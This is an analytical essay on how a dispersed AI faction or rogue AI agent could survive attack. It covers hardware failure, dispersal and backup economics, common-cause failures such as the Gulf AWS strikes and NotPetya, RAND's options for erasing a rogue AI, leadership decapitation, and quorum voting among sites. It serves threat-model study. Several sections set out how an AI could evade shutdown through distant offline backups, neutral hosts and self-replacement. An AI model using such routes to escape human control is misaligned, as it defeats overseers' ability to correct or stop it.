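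Servers would fail much faster than individual chips. If a model needs all eight chips in a server and each has a 9 percent chance of failing in a year, only 47 percent of servers still have all eight working after a year. If a technician builds complete servers from the good chips in broken ones, the faction loses only about 9 percent of its capacity instead of 53. But someone has to do that work and also replace failed fans, pumps and power supplies. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which analyzes two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to absorb ordinary failures.

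A siege would probably succeed or fail well before the chips wore out. A site without grid power stops when its fuel runs out, and one without technicians loses more servers every month.

### What one more site costs, and what it costs to destroy

The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender pays for one more site with what an attacker pays to destroy it. Wohlstetter made this comparison for bomber bases. For digital agents, the ratio depends heavily on the size of the site.

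Suppose a missile costs $2 million and an attacker needs fifty of them to get through a large data center's defenses and destroy it. (The missile figures and the disk price below are invented.) The attack would cost $100 million. The Colossus 2 data center cost $35.8 billion, about 360 times as much. Even if the attack were ten times as expensive, it would cost far less than the data center. Now suppose the target is a $100 disk in somebody's attic. One missile costs 20,000 times as much as the disk, and the attacker would also have to pay to find the disk.

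A small running site falls in between. A faction could put an eight-chip server in an office basement for $500,000, and destroying it would take one $2 million missile. For the price of the 60-megawatt site, the faction could fill about 4,500 basements, and an attacker would need $9 billion in missiles to destroy them all. With these numbers, the exchange favors the attacker only when a site is worth more than the attack on it, so it can favor the defender even when the targets are running copies rather than stored files.

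Companies still build huge sites because they are efficient and because training large models requires chips that can exchange data quickly. Salpekar and colleagues report that messages between buildings take about thirty times as long as messages within a rack. Workers on separate tasks could tolerate this delay, but 4,500 basements would be poorly suited to training the next model. The basements would also depend on the public grid, and an attacker could stop hundreds of them by blacking out a region with a few missiles. Generators would help, but they would need regular fuel deliveries, which an enemy might notice.

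Rebuilding a data center takes time as well as money. Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and its first large group of chips was running about eight months later. They had access to the world's chip supply and were not under attack. Attackers can undo such work in an hour, and the 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that they already regard these buildings as targets.

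However, the cheapest attack does the least lasting damage. Goedecke estimates that 50 to 70 percent of spending on a data center goes to the server racks, and the rest to things such as land, power and cooling. Missiles that hit only the chillers stop the whole site but may leave most of its value intact. The defender can repair the cooling or move the chips, so the attacker has to strike again or spend more on the first attack.

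### Ways around the dependence

A surviving remnant might rebuild. If a faction kept 1 percent of its machines and doubled them every seven months, the pace at which the single-site record has grown, it would be back to full strength in just under four years. But that pace required the whole world's chip factories. A remnant without access to them couldn't double even once, and rebuilding the chip industry without people isn't possible today. The remnant would recover faster by taking over existing machines. Renting them is already possible, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading laboratories, so there is plenty of hardware to rent or steal if the war has spared it.

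Robots could eventually take over the maintenance. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years. Both accept that factories already make humanoid robots (thousands or tens of thousands, as Cotra understands it) and that these robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames the AI that controls them, which could improve as quickly as other AI has. Lee points to hands that lack a human sense of touch and to parts that wear out. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots he thinks the job requires.

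Lee's best evidence is Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the interview. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence that physical machines spread slowly in peacetime, when each one has to earn a profit. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a faction fighting for survival could deploy them, because that faction would pay for robots that no restaurant could afford. Cotra also thinks very capable systems might skip robots and design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, though no such machines exist.

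Cotra and Lee both discussed a halfway stage in which an AI system directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might then be enough, with machines doing everything else. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. A faction could shelter a whole workforce of a few thousand beside its machines, but a workforce of tens of millions would be about as exposed as the population of a large country.

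Smaller models already reduce the need for hardware. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) describes a model with 119 billion parameters that can write software and do research tasks. At one byte per parameter, it would take up less than half the memory of a single MI355X. Efficiency may improve much further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at fifty times human speed, on 6 percent of its computing power. If that happened, one surviving data center could hold a formidable force. But the enemy would probably have similar methods, and the side with more working hardware could still run more copies or larger models. Efficiency helps a damaged faction most with tasks of a fixed size, such as running one competent commander.

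Burying a site makes it harder to destroy. A few commercial data centers operate in old bunkers and mines, such as Pionen in Stockholm, but the largest AI sites are ordinary buildings on the surface. A buried 60-megawatt site would still need large pipes or vents to the surface to get rid of its heat, and an attacker who can't break through the rock can try to block or destroy them. Burial suits a command server better, since a dozen or so kilowatts of heat is much easier to disperse unnoticed.

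A data center in orbit could run on sunlight instead of the grid. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025, but by Epoch's central estimate, a million digital workers would need about 70,000 of them. A larger station would need big solar panels and radiators, both easy to damage, and any capable enemy could track its orbit. Replacing a failed chip would require a rocket launch.

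## Whether every copy can be lost at once

The formula *p*ⁿ for the chance of losing all *n* copies makes fifty copies look almost indestructible, but it works only if losing one copy doesn't make losing the others more likely. In practice, the losses are often linked. A single event or flaw can disable many copies at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Examples can include a war that reaches every site or a faulty update that every machine installs on the same night.

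### Why extra copies stop helping

Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, and there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that destroys them all. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented.) The chance of losing all *n* copies is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Number of copies | Total loss, independent losses only | Total loss, with a 1% common cause |
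|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.0% |

Adding copies shrinks the risk of losing them all toward zero if losses are independent, but only to 1 percent if a common cause can destroy every copy, because the thousandth copy is as exposed to the shared event as the first. With seven copies, independent losses add only about 0.8 percentage points to the total risk, less than the common cause does. From then on, making the shared event rarer or putting one copy beyond its reach helps more than adding copies. With twenty copies, halving the chance of the event roughly halves the total risk, while increasing the number of copies to a thousand reduces it by about one part in ten thousand.

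Repair doesn't lower this floor, because engineers need a surviving copy to work from. If the 1 percent is an annual figure, the chance of losing everything within fifty years is about 39 percent, however quickly they replace ordinary losses.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with spare pumps and generators for emergencies. As a rough rule, they estimate what share of a part's failures would also disable its spare, called the beta factor. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand attempts to start it, and 5 percent of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

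Operators rarely know how high their own floor is. They can measure how often disks fail, but events that destroy every copy are too rare to count, so any estimate depends on which events the estimator thought to include. Forethought's two exceptions, global catastrophes and intelligent action, are both common causes, meaning that a single event can destroy many copies, and in a war an enemy is trying to bring such an event about.

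### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out storage and computing from groups of data centers called regions. Each region contains several availability zones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the zones are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and networking, so losing one should not take a region offline. In *Now Open*, its 2019 announcement of a region in Bahrain, AWS told customers that the region's three zones would let them meet their disaster-recovery requirements.

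This claim was reasonable for fires and power cuts. If each of the three zones had a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, independently of the others, all three would burn down in the same year about once in a million years.

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE. Another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Several of the UAE's biggest banks and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruptions.

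AWS at first expected a short outage in Bahrain, according to the status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). On the morning of March 2, it expected recovery to take "many hours" and advised customers to use the region's two undamaged zones. By the afternoon it expected recovery to take at least a day, and late that night it began recommending that customers copy their data out of the region if they could. Customers who followed only the first advice moved to a zone that also became inaccessible within weeks.

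Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*. Around the start of April a second zone failed, and the whole region went offline. On April 1 the database company MongoDB, which runs its service partly on AWS machines, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases in Bahrain were down and that customers could not move them to other regions or restore them from backups. In an earlier update, in March, it had said that customers with replicas in unaffected regions might notice little or nothing.

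On September 15, AWS said that data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones, was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including one that it had said, just after the first strikes, was operating normally. In a statement quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*, AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

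Later attacks may have contributed to the loss. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed an AWS site in Bahrain (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). DCOD's *Amazon a définitivement perdu des données après des frappes de l'Iran* (2026) says satellite images confirmed a missile strike that month.

AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The business news site EnterpriseAM got its website back within days by moving to another region and restoring the missing data by hand from its local systems. AWS has not said how many customers lost data permanently or how much they lost, so outsiders cannot calculate a survival rate.

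A digital agent stored only in Bahrain would have been permanently lost, even with a copy in every zone there, but a single backup in Europe would have saved it. Iran hit Bahrain and the UAE on the same day, so if the agent had kept one copy in each country, its survival would have depended on which UAE zone held the second copy.

Recovery would probably be harder in a war against an AI faction. About a month passed between the first strike on Bahrain and the loss of the whole region, which gave customers time to copy data out of the undamaged zones. If missiles had hit all three zones within an hour, only copies that already existed elsewhere would have survived. Iran also had no obvious reason to attack those copies. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there, and damaging the site achieved that aim even if customers' data survived elsewhere.

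Restoring the machines has taken far longer than restoring the data. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reported that more than 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted more than six months after the strikes. AWS had restored five at each location. Customers could work around the disruption because AWS had spare machines on other continents, which an AI faction might not have.

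The strikes have changed how at least one government plans to build data centers. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE is redesigning a five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the replacement as a network of smaller, hardened sites. The plan was not final in late October, when EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Iranian officials had renewed their threats against AI companies in the region. Spreading out would make Iran use more missiles to do the same damage, but every site would still be in one small country, at which Iran has already fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles.

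### Copies at a distance

An accident can also destroy every copy of a set of data. On September 26, 2025, a battery fire broke out at a data center in Daejeon that ran computer systems for the South Korean government. Officials eventually counted 709 systems out of action. The fire destroyed 96 of them, including G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building, because the system was considered too large to back up elsewhere. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the bare disks for another copy would have cost about $17,000.

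Most of the other systems had backups at a separate site, but fewer than a third of all the systems were running again two weeks later. The government had distant copies of its data but not enough distant machines ready to use them. An AI faction in the same position would still have its weights but would have to wait weeks for servers to run them.

When a fire broke out at the French cloud company OVHcloud in March 2021, the automated backups of one customer, Bati Courtage, were in the same Strasbourg building as the server they were meant to protect, according to DCOD. Bati Courtage sued for a little over six million euros, and a court awarded it 100,000.

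Estonia deliberately keeps copies of its most important state databases, such as the population and land registers, about 1,600 kilometers from Tallinn, in a data center in Luxembourg that it calls a data embassy. A 2017 agreement between the two countries makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. An invader could occupy all of Estonia without gaining control of those copies. No invasion has tested the arrangement, though, and a register of citizens would be of limited use without a functioning government.

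Ukraine's version has been tested in war. Ukrainian law kept most government data on servers inside the country until parliament changed it in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then began moving their systems to commercial data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a government data center, but that the government kept its civil and military operations going by moving its systems abroad. Microsoft sells such services and provided them to Ukraine, so it has an interest in crediting the move. Still, the Ukrainian government continued to function, and Russia could not bomb the new sites without attacking NATO members.

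Distance protected Ukraine's copies, and so did the fact that attacking them would have widened the war. An AI faction could get the same protection by placing copies in neutral countries, if any would accept them, but it would then depend on its hosts. If one company or government hosted every foreign copy, it could switch them all off at once.

The law can also prevent dispersal until it is too late. Ukraine changed its rules about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. The UAE, which generally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, let some of them move it abroad only after the strikes.

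### When the copies stay in step

Having computers around the world did very little to protect the shipping company Maersk from NotPetya, malicious software that made every computer it infected unusable. Russian military hackers spread NotPetya in June 2017 by hijacking the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. It reached Maersk through an office in Odesa and spread across the company's worldwide network (Andy Greenberg, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, 2018).

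Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that store user accounts and control who can log in to what. They constantly copied one another's data, so any one of them could be used to restore the rest. The NotPetya malware wiped every one that was connected. The only one left intact was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take it offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the drive to England by way of Nigeria.

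Maersk had backups of nearly all its other servers, three to seven days old. Like an agent's keys, the domain controllers' data was a small part of the total, but the company couldn't rebuild its network without it. Using the drive from Ghana, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, according to its chairman.

If each of 150 servers had even a 90 percent chance of being wiped, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all would be about one in seven million. Yet only a power cut kept Maersk from losing every copy to the NotPetya malware. Constant copying between servers protected the company against a fire in any one office, but it required all the servers to be connected, and NotPetya spread through those connections. An unplugged disk in the building next door would have been safer from this attack than a connected replica on another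 continent.

Even without an attacker, synchronization spreads mistakes such as accidental deletions. Majority voting, which Forethought's argument uses to correct random errors, can also spread corruption. If a corrupted update has reached three of five copies, the vote overwrites the two good ones.

### Flaws that every copy shares

NotPetya attacked the computers that held Maersk's data. A flaw in an agent's own weights or code would be harder to escape, because every exact copy includes it.

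The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight in 1996, one as a backup for the other. The inquiry board found that the backup shut down when the software produced a number too large for the space set aside for it. The main computer, running the same software on nearly the same data, failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket broke up about forty seconds into the flight. A spare of the same design protects against damage and wear, which usually affect one unit at a time, but not against a mistake in the design.

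Copies of a digital agent could fail in the same way. Instances with the same weights tend to respond alike to similar situations, so the kind of false report that deceives one will probably deceive the others. Differences in their states cause some variation in how they respond, but a faction that keeps its replicas closely synchronized removes most of it.

Updates create the same risk in software that was sound to begin with. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update containing an error that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many of the machines could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

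Some people see shared errors as a useful weakness. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent permanent concentrations of power, agrees with Forethought that digital agents could preserve their values almost perfectly. It therefore suggests introducing errors into an AI system that has entrenched itself, for example by adding random noise to its weights as it runs. The group concedes this would fail against a system able to modify its own architecture, and it has not tested the idea.

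### What variety costs

The obvious defense is to run different models at different sites, so that they don't all share the same flaw. This is expensive because each model needs its own training. A faction that splits its training budget between two models will probably end up with two weaker ones. It also has to test and maintain both, and decide what to do when their outputs conflict.

Independently written software may also provide less variety than expected. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

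Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. This is not very surprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Adding a second model should still reduce the chance that both fail together, but by less than if their errors were independent.

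Variety has another drawback for an agent that cares about its own survival. A model with different weights is a different agent, so if a flaw destroys the original and such a model takes over, only the faction survives. An agent could reasonably decide that variety protects its goals but not itself, and it might trust a differently trained successor less than a copy.

Offline backups are cheaper, but they help only if they predate the corruption. Suppose a faction makes a backup every day and keeps each one for a week. If a corrupted update goes unnoticed for ten days, every remaining backup contains it. Keeping each backup for thirty days would leave about twenty good ones, but the newest would be about ten days old, so the faction would lose about ten days of state even with its buildings undamaged.

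Another option is to install updates gradually. If a faction updates a tenth of its sites each day and detects a faulty update within the first day, it loses only a tenth of its sites. But an urgent repair would take ten days to reach the last site, and an enemy who knew about the flaw could exploit it at any site not yet repaired.

The table shows which measures would probably leave at least one usable copy after four kinds of event.

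| Measure | Fire in one building | War across one region | Corrupted update | Flaw in the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica in a nearby city | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Replica on another continent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Offline backup in the same building | No | No | Yes, if older than the update | No |
| Offline backup on another continent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if older than the update | No |
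| Different model on another continent | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often |

An offline backup on another continent is the best value for most factions. It preserves the data through the first three kinds of event for the price of some disks and a courier. A faction that can't wait for a restart must also pay for connected replicas, and the connection exposes them to shared risks.

### Trying to reach every copy on Earth

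In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three methods that the United States might be able to use, alone and at short notice, to destroy a digital agent that had already spread around the world. He imagined an AI system outside human control that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or the US government, so even extremely destructive responses were worth considering.

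The most violent method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden high voltage in the wires and circuits below. The pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter at its strongest, which would put 500 volts on a wire one centimeter long, possibly enough to ruin a small component. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, which would leave about 50 volts. Large data centers may well offer similar shielding. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

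The strongest part of the pulse also covers a limited area. One weapon could produce more than three-quarters of the maximum field over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometers of land at that strength would take about 150 detonations. Vermeer gives this as an extreme hypothetical example, and targeting only known data centers would take fewer. The detonations could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

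Long cables pick up far more energy than short wires, so the pulse would threaten power grids more than small devices. An unplugged disk in a metal cabinet would probably be among the safest electronic objects in the country. Vermeer warns that an AI system might restore itself from backups after the attack, while people had lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and respond with their own weapons.

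His second method is to shut down the internet, which has no single off switch. One approach is to target the system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require control of most of the large companies that carry the traffic, many of them outside the United States. Another is to target the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier because only twelve organizations run the directory's root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. However, many other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

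Physically cutting the connections would take longer. Networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the ten or twenty largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some. Even a complete shutdown would not destroy any copies. It would stop the copies from spreading and working together, which could matter a great deal in a war, but someone would still have to find and remove each one without the internet to help organize the search.

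The third method uses specialized AI against the rogue system. One program would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find copies and delete them. Identical copies would be easier to find, since whatever identified one would help identify the rest. Neither tool exists, and Vermeer notes that a program built to spread by itself could also get out of control.

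He judges that existing technical tools are unlikely to solve the problem reliably, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He calls the analysis preliminary. It draws on published research about pulses and networks, not new experiments, and most of its conclusions depend on how capable the rogue system is. A system is much harder to contain if it can find new routes through a damaged internet.

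The paper also leaves out the methods an army would probably try first. Vermeer excluded missile strikes on power stations and data centers because an initial look suggested they would be hard to scale worldwide. He also excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI system. He assumed the system could keep running without human maintainers, which no current system can do.

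These choices suit Vermeer's question of how to stop a system that might be anywhere. His findings are therefore good evidence that an attacker would struggle to erase every copy, but weaker evidence about a war against an AI faction with ten known data centers, grid power and human technicians. Where an attacker can identify specific targets, he thinks other responses, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers, would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

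## Whether destroying the leadership disables a dispersed agent

An attacker who can't reach every copy of a digital agent might still win by destroying the few sites that give orders. Governments have tried such decapitation strikes on human opponents often enough for researchers to count the results.

Losing a leader can deprive an organization of a skill that nobody else has. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) gives the example of Rohana Wijeweera, who planned two communist uprisings in Sri Lanka. Each time the government captured him, his commanders failed to carry out his plans, and the uprising soon collapsed.

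A successor may have the skill to lead but lack the authority. Price writes in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that the people who tried to take over West Germany's Red Army Faction after the arrest of its leader, Andreas Baader, may have been better managers than he was, but they had weaker ideological credentials and never gained the same control. Rivals may also fight over the succession, or nobody may be ready to take over. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, was so afraid of a coup that he prepared no one to replace him. An attacker can also leave the leader alive and cut the lines that carry orders, which has much the same effect until the lines are restored.

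Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters a great deal and is hard to replace. A digital agent that directs every unit of an AI faction may matter more than any human general, because few of its subordinates can plan for themselves. But copying makes the agent much easier to replace.

### What happened to human organizations

Price, a US Army officer, studied 207 terrorist groups that were active between 1970 and 2008. After the authorities killed or captured its top leader, a group was 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as other groups, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. Price compared yearly risk, which is fairer than comparing totals because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. The gap in the totals is smaller, since about 71 percent of the groups that lost a leader this way had ended by 2008, compared with 58 percent of the rest.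 Losing the leader in its first year made a group almost nine times as likely to end, but the effect was about half as large in ten-year-old groups and may have disappeared in twenty-year-old ones.

Such comparisons can mislead if governments catch leaders mainly when the governments are already winning. To address this, Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, since luck often decides which succeed. In 1916, for example, the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa reportedly drank at least half a cup of coffee poisoned by an American general's agents and became only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts Johnston found in 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, 46 removed the leader. When an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government was 32 points more likely to win.

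The political scientist Jenna Jordan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Leadership Decapitation*. She examined 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 and found that groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that didn't. The most active groups became more active. She argues that groups survive if they have a bureaucracy, popular support, or an ideology that doesn't depend on the leader to explain it. Hamas had all three, and its leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, according to a 2023 NDU Press review of her book.

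The three researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, and Jordan objected in *Article Review 15* (2012) that this could bias their results toward success. She also noted that only about 30 percent of Price's groups ended within two years of losing their leader. If a group collapses ten years later, something else may have caused it. Price considers a two-year limit arbitrary, because a strike can do lasting damage that takes longer to show. Johnston studied insurgents, who don't necessarily attack civilians as terrorists do, and his data end before many of the killings that Jordan counted.

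Johnston's method is the best of the three at separating the effect of a strike from its timing, so his result is good evidence that removing the top leader of an insurgency often helps the government. He adds that removing the leader works better as part of a wider campaign than alone. But Price and Jordan agree that decapitation does little to organizations more than about twenty years old, which have had time to develop routines. All three studied armed groups outside government, many of them secret. A state that has handed command to software, with written procedures and a replacement ready, has more in common with the organizations that survive.

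### Iran after February 28

American and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026, killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader. Vatanka (2026) observed in *After Khamenei* that he had shaped every major decision on war and peace for nearly four decades. The defense minister, the armed forces chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organization, died the same day. The Irish Times (2026) reported that a strike on a single meeting in Tehran killed 30 key officials.

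Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf the next day. SOFREP's *The Decapitation Fallacy, and Why Removing a Leader Rarely Removes a System* reports that a three-member council had taken over the Supreme Leader's duties by that afternoon. It also describes missile attacks on American bases across the Gulf and a drone attack on a British base in Cyprus. Khamenei's son Mojtaba later succeeded him. Iran kept replacing the leaders it lost and went on fighting until a deal was announced in June, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

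Iran had planned for the loss of its leadership since the mid-2000s. Under a doctrine called mosaic defense, Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided the military command into 31 cells that could each operate if the others were destroyed, according to The National (2026). This let Iran keep firing missiles but weakened central control over them. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Iranian Regime in Wartime Transformation* reports that Iran's president and foreign minister said the country didn't intend to harm its Arab neighbors, while units ignored them and kept firing.

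One case is enough to disprove the claim that killing a country's top leaders always stops its forces, but it can't show how often forces would keep fighting. There is also no way to measure how much better Iran would have fought with Khamenei alive. Some of the damage may appear later. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Ynet that the regime was already changing and that the process could take years.

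Iran's forces did all this without backup copies of their leaders. They already had authority to act when the strikes came, and they had deputies. A digital agent can delegate in the same way, so being able to restore a dead leader may help a well-prepared side less than it first seems.

### What a restored copy replaces

An agent restored from a backup keeps all its skill but loses any plans it made after that backup, whereas Wijeweera's commanders had his plans but lacked his skill. An agent might save its state at eleven, order a reserve brigade to cross a river at noon, and lose the building it runs in at half past twelve. The copy that starts up at two wouldn't know that the brigade had moved. It might send a second brigade to the same crossing, or promise the first one to a commander elsewhere.

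The restored agent can recover some of what the destroyed instance knew by asking every unit to report its position and latest orders. It can't recover a private promise to an ally, or the reason for an odd-looking order, if no one else knew about it. A copy may also be easier to predict than a human deputy, because an enemy who has stolen the weights can run the agent on simulated battles and see how it tends to respond.

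Most of an AI faction's forces, such as drones, obey any order with a valid signature. Their leader therefore doesn't need the charisma that Price thinks terrorist leaders depend on heavily because they have no legal authority. But human officers and allied governments may doubt that the restored agent is the one they dealt with yesterday, and they have some reason to doubt it if the agent has forgotten the conversation.

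Copying helps a dispersed agent most by making its leader easier to replace. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path, trained no deputy because a capable one might have overthrown him. A digital agent has less to fear from a copy with the same goals, so it can keep a fully capable replacement at every site. The sites still have to communicate to establish which replacement is in command.

Copying does nothing to repair communications, and the enemy may find it easier to cut cables and jam radios than to find the agent.

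### Five sites and three votes

Engineers who run one service on several computers usually prevent conflicting decisions with a quorum, the number of sites that must agree before the system may act. Suppose a faction runs a replica at each of five sites, called A, B, C, D and E, and requires three votes for any order. (The sites and all the numbers that follow are invented.)

Site A proposes that the northern units withdraw and sends the proposal to the other four sites. B and C check it, record a yes vote and reply. With its own vote, A now has three of the five votes, so it sends out the order with proof of the votes. D and E can learn of the decision later.

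With five sites, three is the smallest safe number of votes because any two groups of three share at least one site. If A, B and C vote to withdraw, C, D and E can't all vote to advance, because C has already recorded its vote and can't cast a conflicting one.

If missiles destroy any two sites, the other three carry on. If they destroy a third, the agent can no longer make decisions, even though two undamaged instances are still running with nearly all its memories. Cutting cables can be just as effective. If a cut separates A, B and C from D and E, the first three stay in command and the other two have to stop. If the cuts leave A with B, C with D, and E alone, all five stop, even though no building is damaged.

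D and E can't solve this by assuming that the others are dead, because a site stops answering whether it has been destroyed or its cable has been cut.

Requiring a majority also changes the value of extra sites. The table compares five sites with fifteen, where a majority is eight, assuming an attack destroys each site independently of the others.

| Chance that each site survives | At least 1 of 5 survives | At least 3 of 5 survive | At least 1 of 15 survives | At least 8 of 15 survive |
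|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 83.7% | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50.0% | almost 100% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 16.3% | 99.5% | 5.0% |

Suppose a dispersed agent needs a majority of its sites to make decisions. Adding sites makes a majority more likely to survive if each site will probably survive, and less likely if each will probably be lost. At a 30 percent survival rate, going from five sites to fifteen makes it almost certain that some copy of the agent survives, but it cuts the chance that the agent can still make decisions from 16 percent to 5.

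The faction can survive more losses if they come gradually. After it loses two of its five sites, the remaining three can vote to remove the lost ones from the list. Two votes out of three are then enough, so it can lose another site and still make decisions. But if an attack destroys three sites at once, the last two don't have enough votes to change the list. Engineers could change it by hand, but if the missing sites were only cut off, the faction would then have two command groups, each with a valid majority under its own list.

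### Sites that lie

The three-vote rule protects against sites that go silent, but not against a site that an enemy has hacked. If A and B vote to withdraw and D and E vote to advance, a hacked C can tell each pair that it votes with them. Each pair then counts three votes for its choice, and the agent sends out two contradictory orders.

If messages can take any length of time to arrive, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 sites to tolerate *f* faulty ones, which may send false or conflicting messages. Those *f* sites may also never answer, so the system must be able to act on votes from *n* − *f* of its *n* sites. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* sites. Up to *f* of the shared sites could be faulty, so the groups must share more than *f* sites to guarantee that at least one works correctly and will not vote both ways. Therefore *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which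 means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

Tolerating one liar therefore takes four sites and three votes, and tolerating two takes seven sites and five votes. A faction with five sites can protect itself against one liar by requiring four votes instead of three. But losing any two sites then stops all decisions, so protection against hacking makes the faction more vulnerable to missiles. The formula also holds only if the enemy can hack no more than *f* sites, which is unlikely if all the sites share the same flaw.

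### Letting isolated sites act alone

The faction could instead allow D and E to give orders whenever they lose contact. This prevents paralysis, but the orders may conflict. D and E might see only that the south is collapsing and accept a ceasefire there, while A, B and C, who know that reinforcements are two hours away, order an attack. The enemy would reasonably conclude that the agent had broken its word. Iran had a similar problem when its ministers offered reassurances that its missile units ignored.

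The faction can reduce the conflict by giving each site its own units, much as Iran did with its 31 cells, so that no unit receives orders from two places. It can then require a quorum only for decisions that bind everyone or can't be undone, such as a ceasefire or a nuclear launch. An isolated site could keep defending its area but couldn't end the war or widen it.

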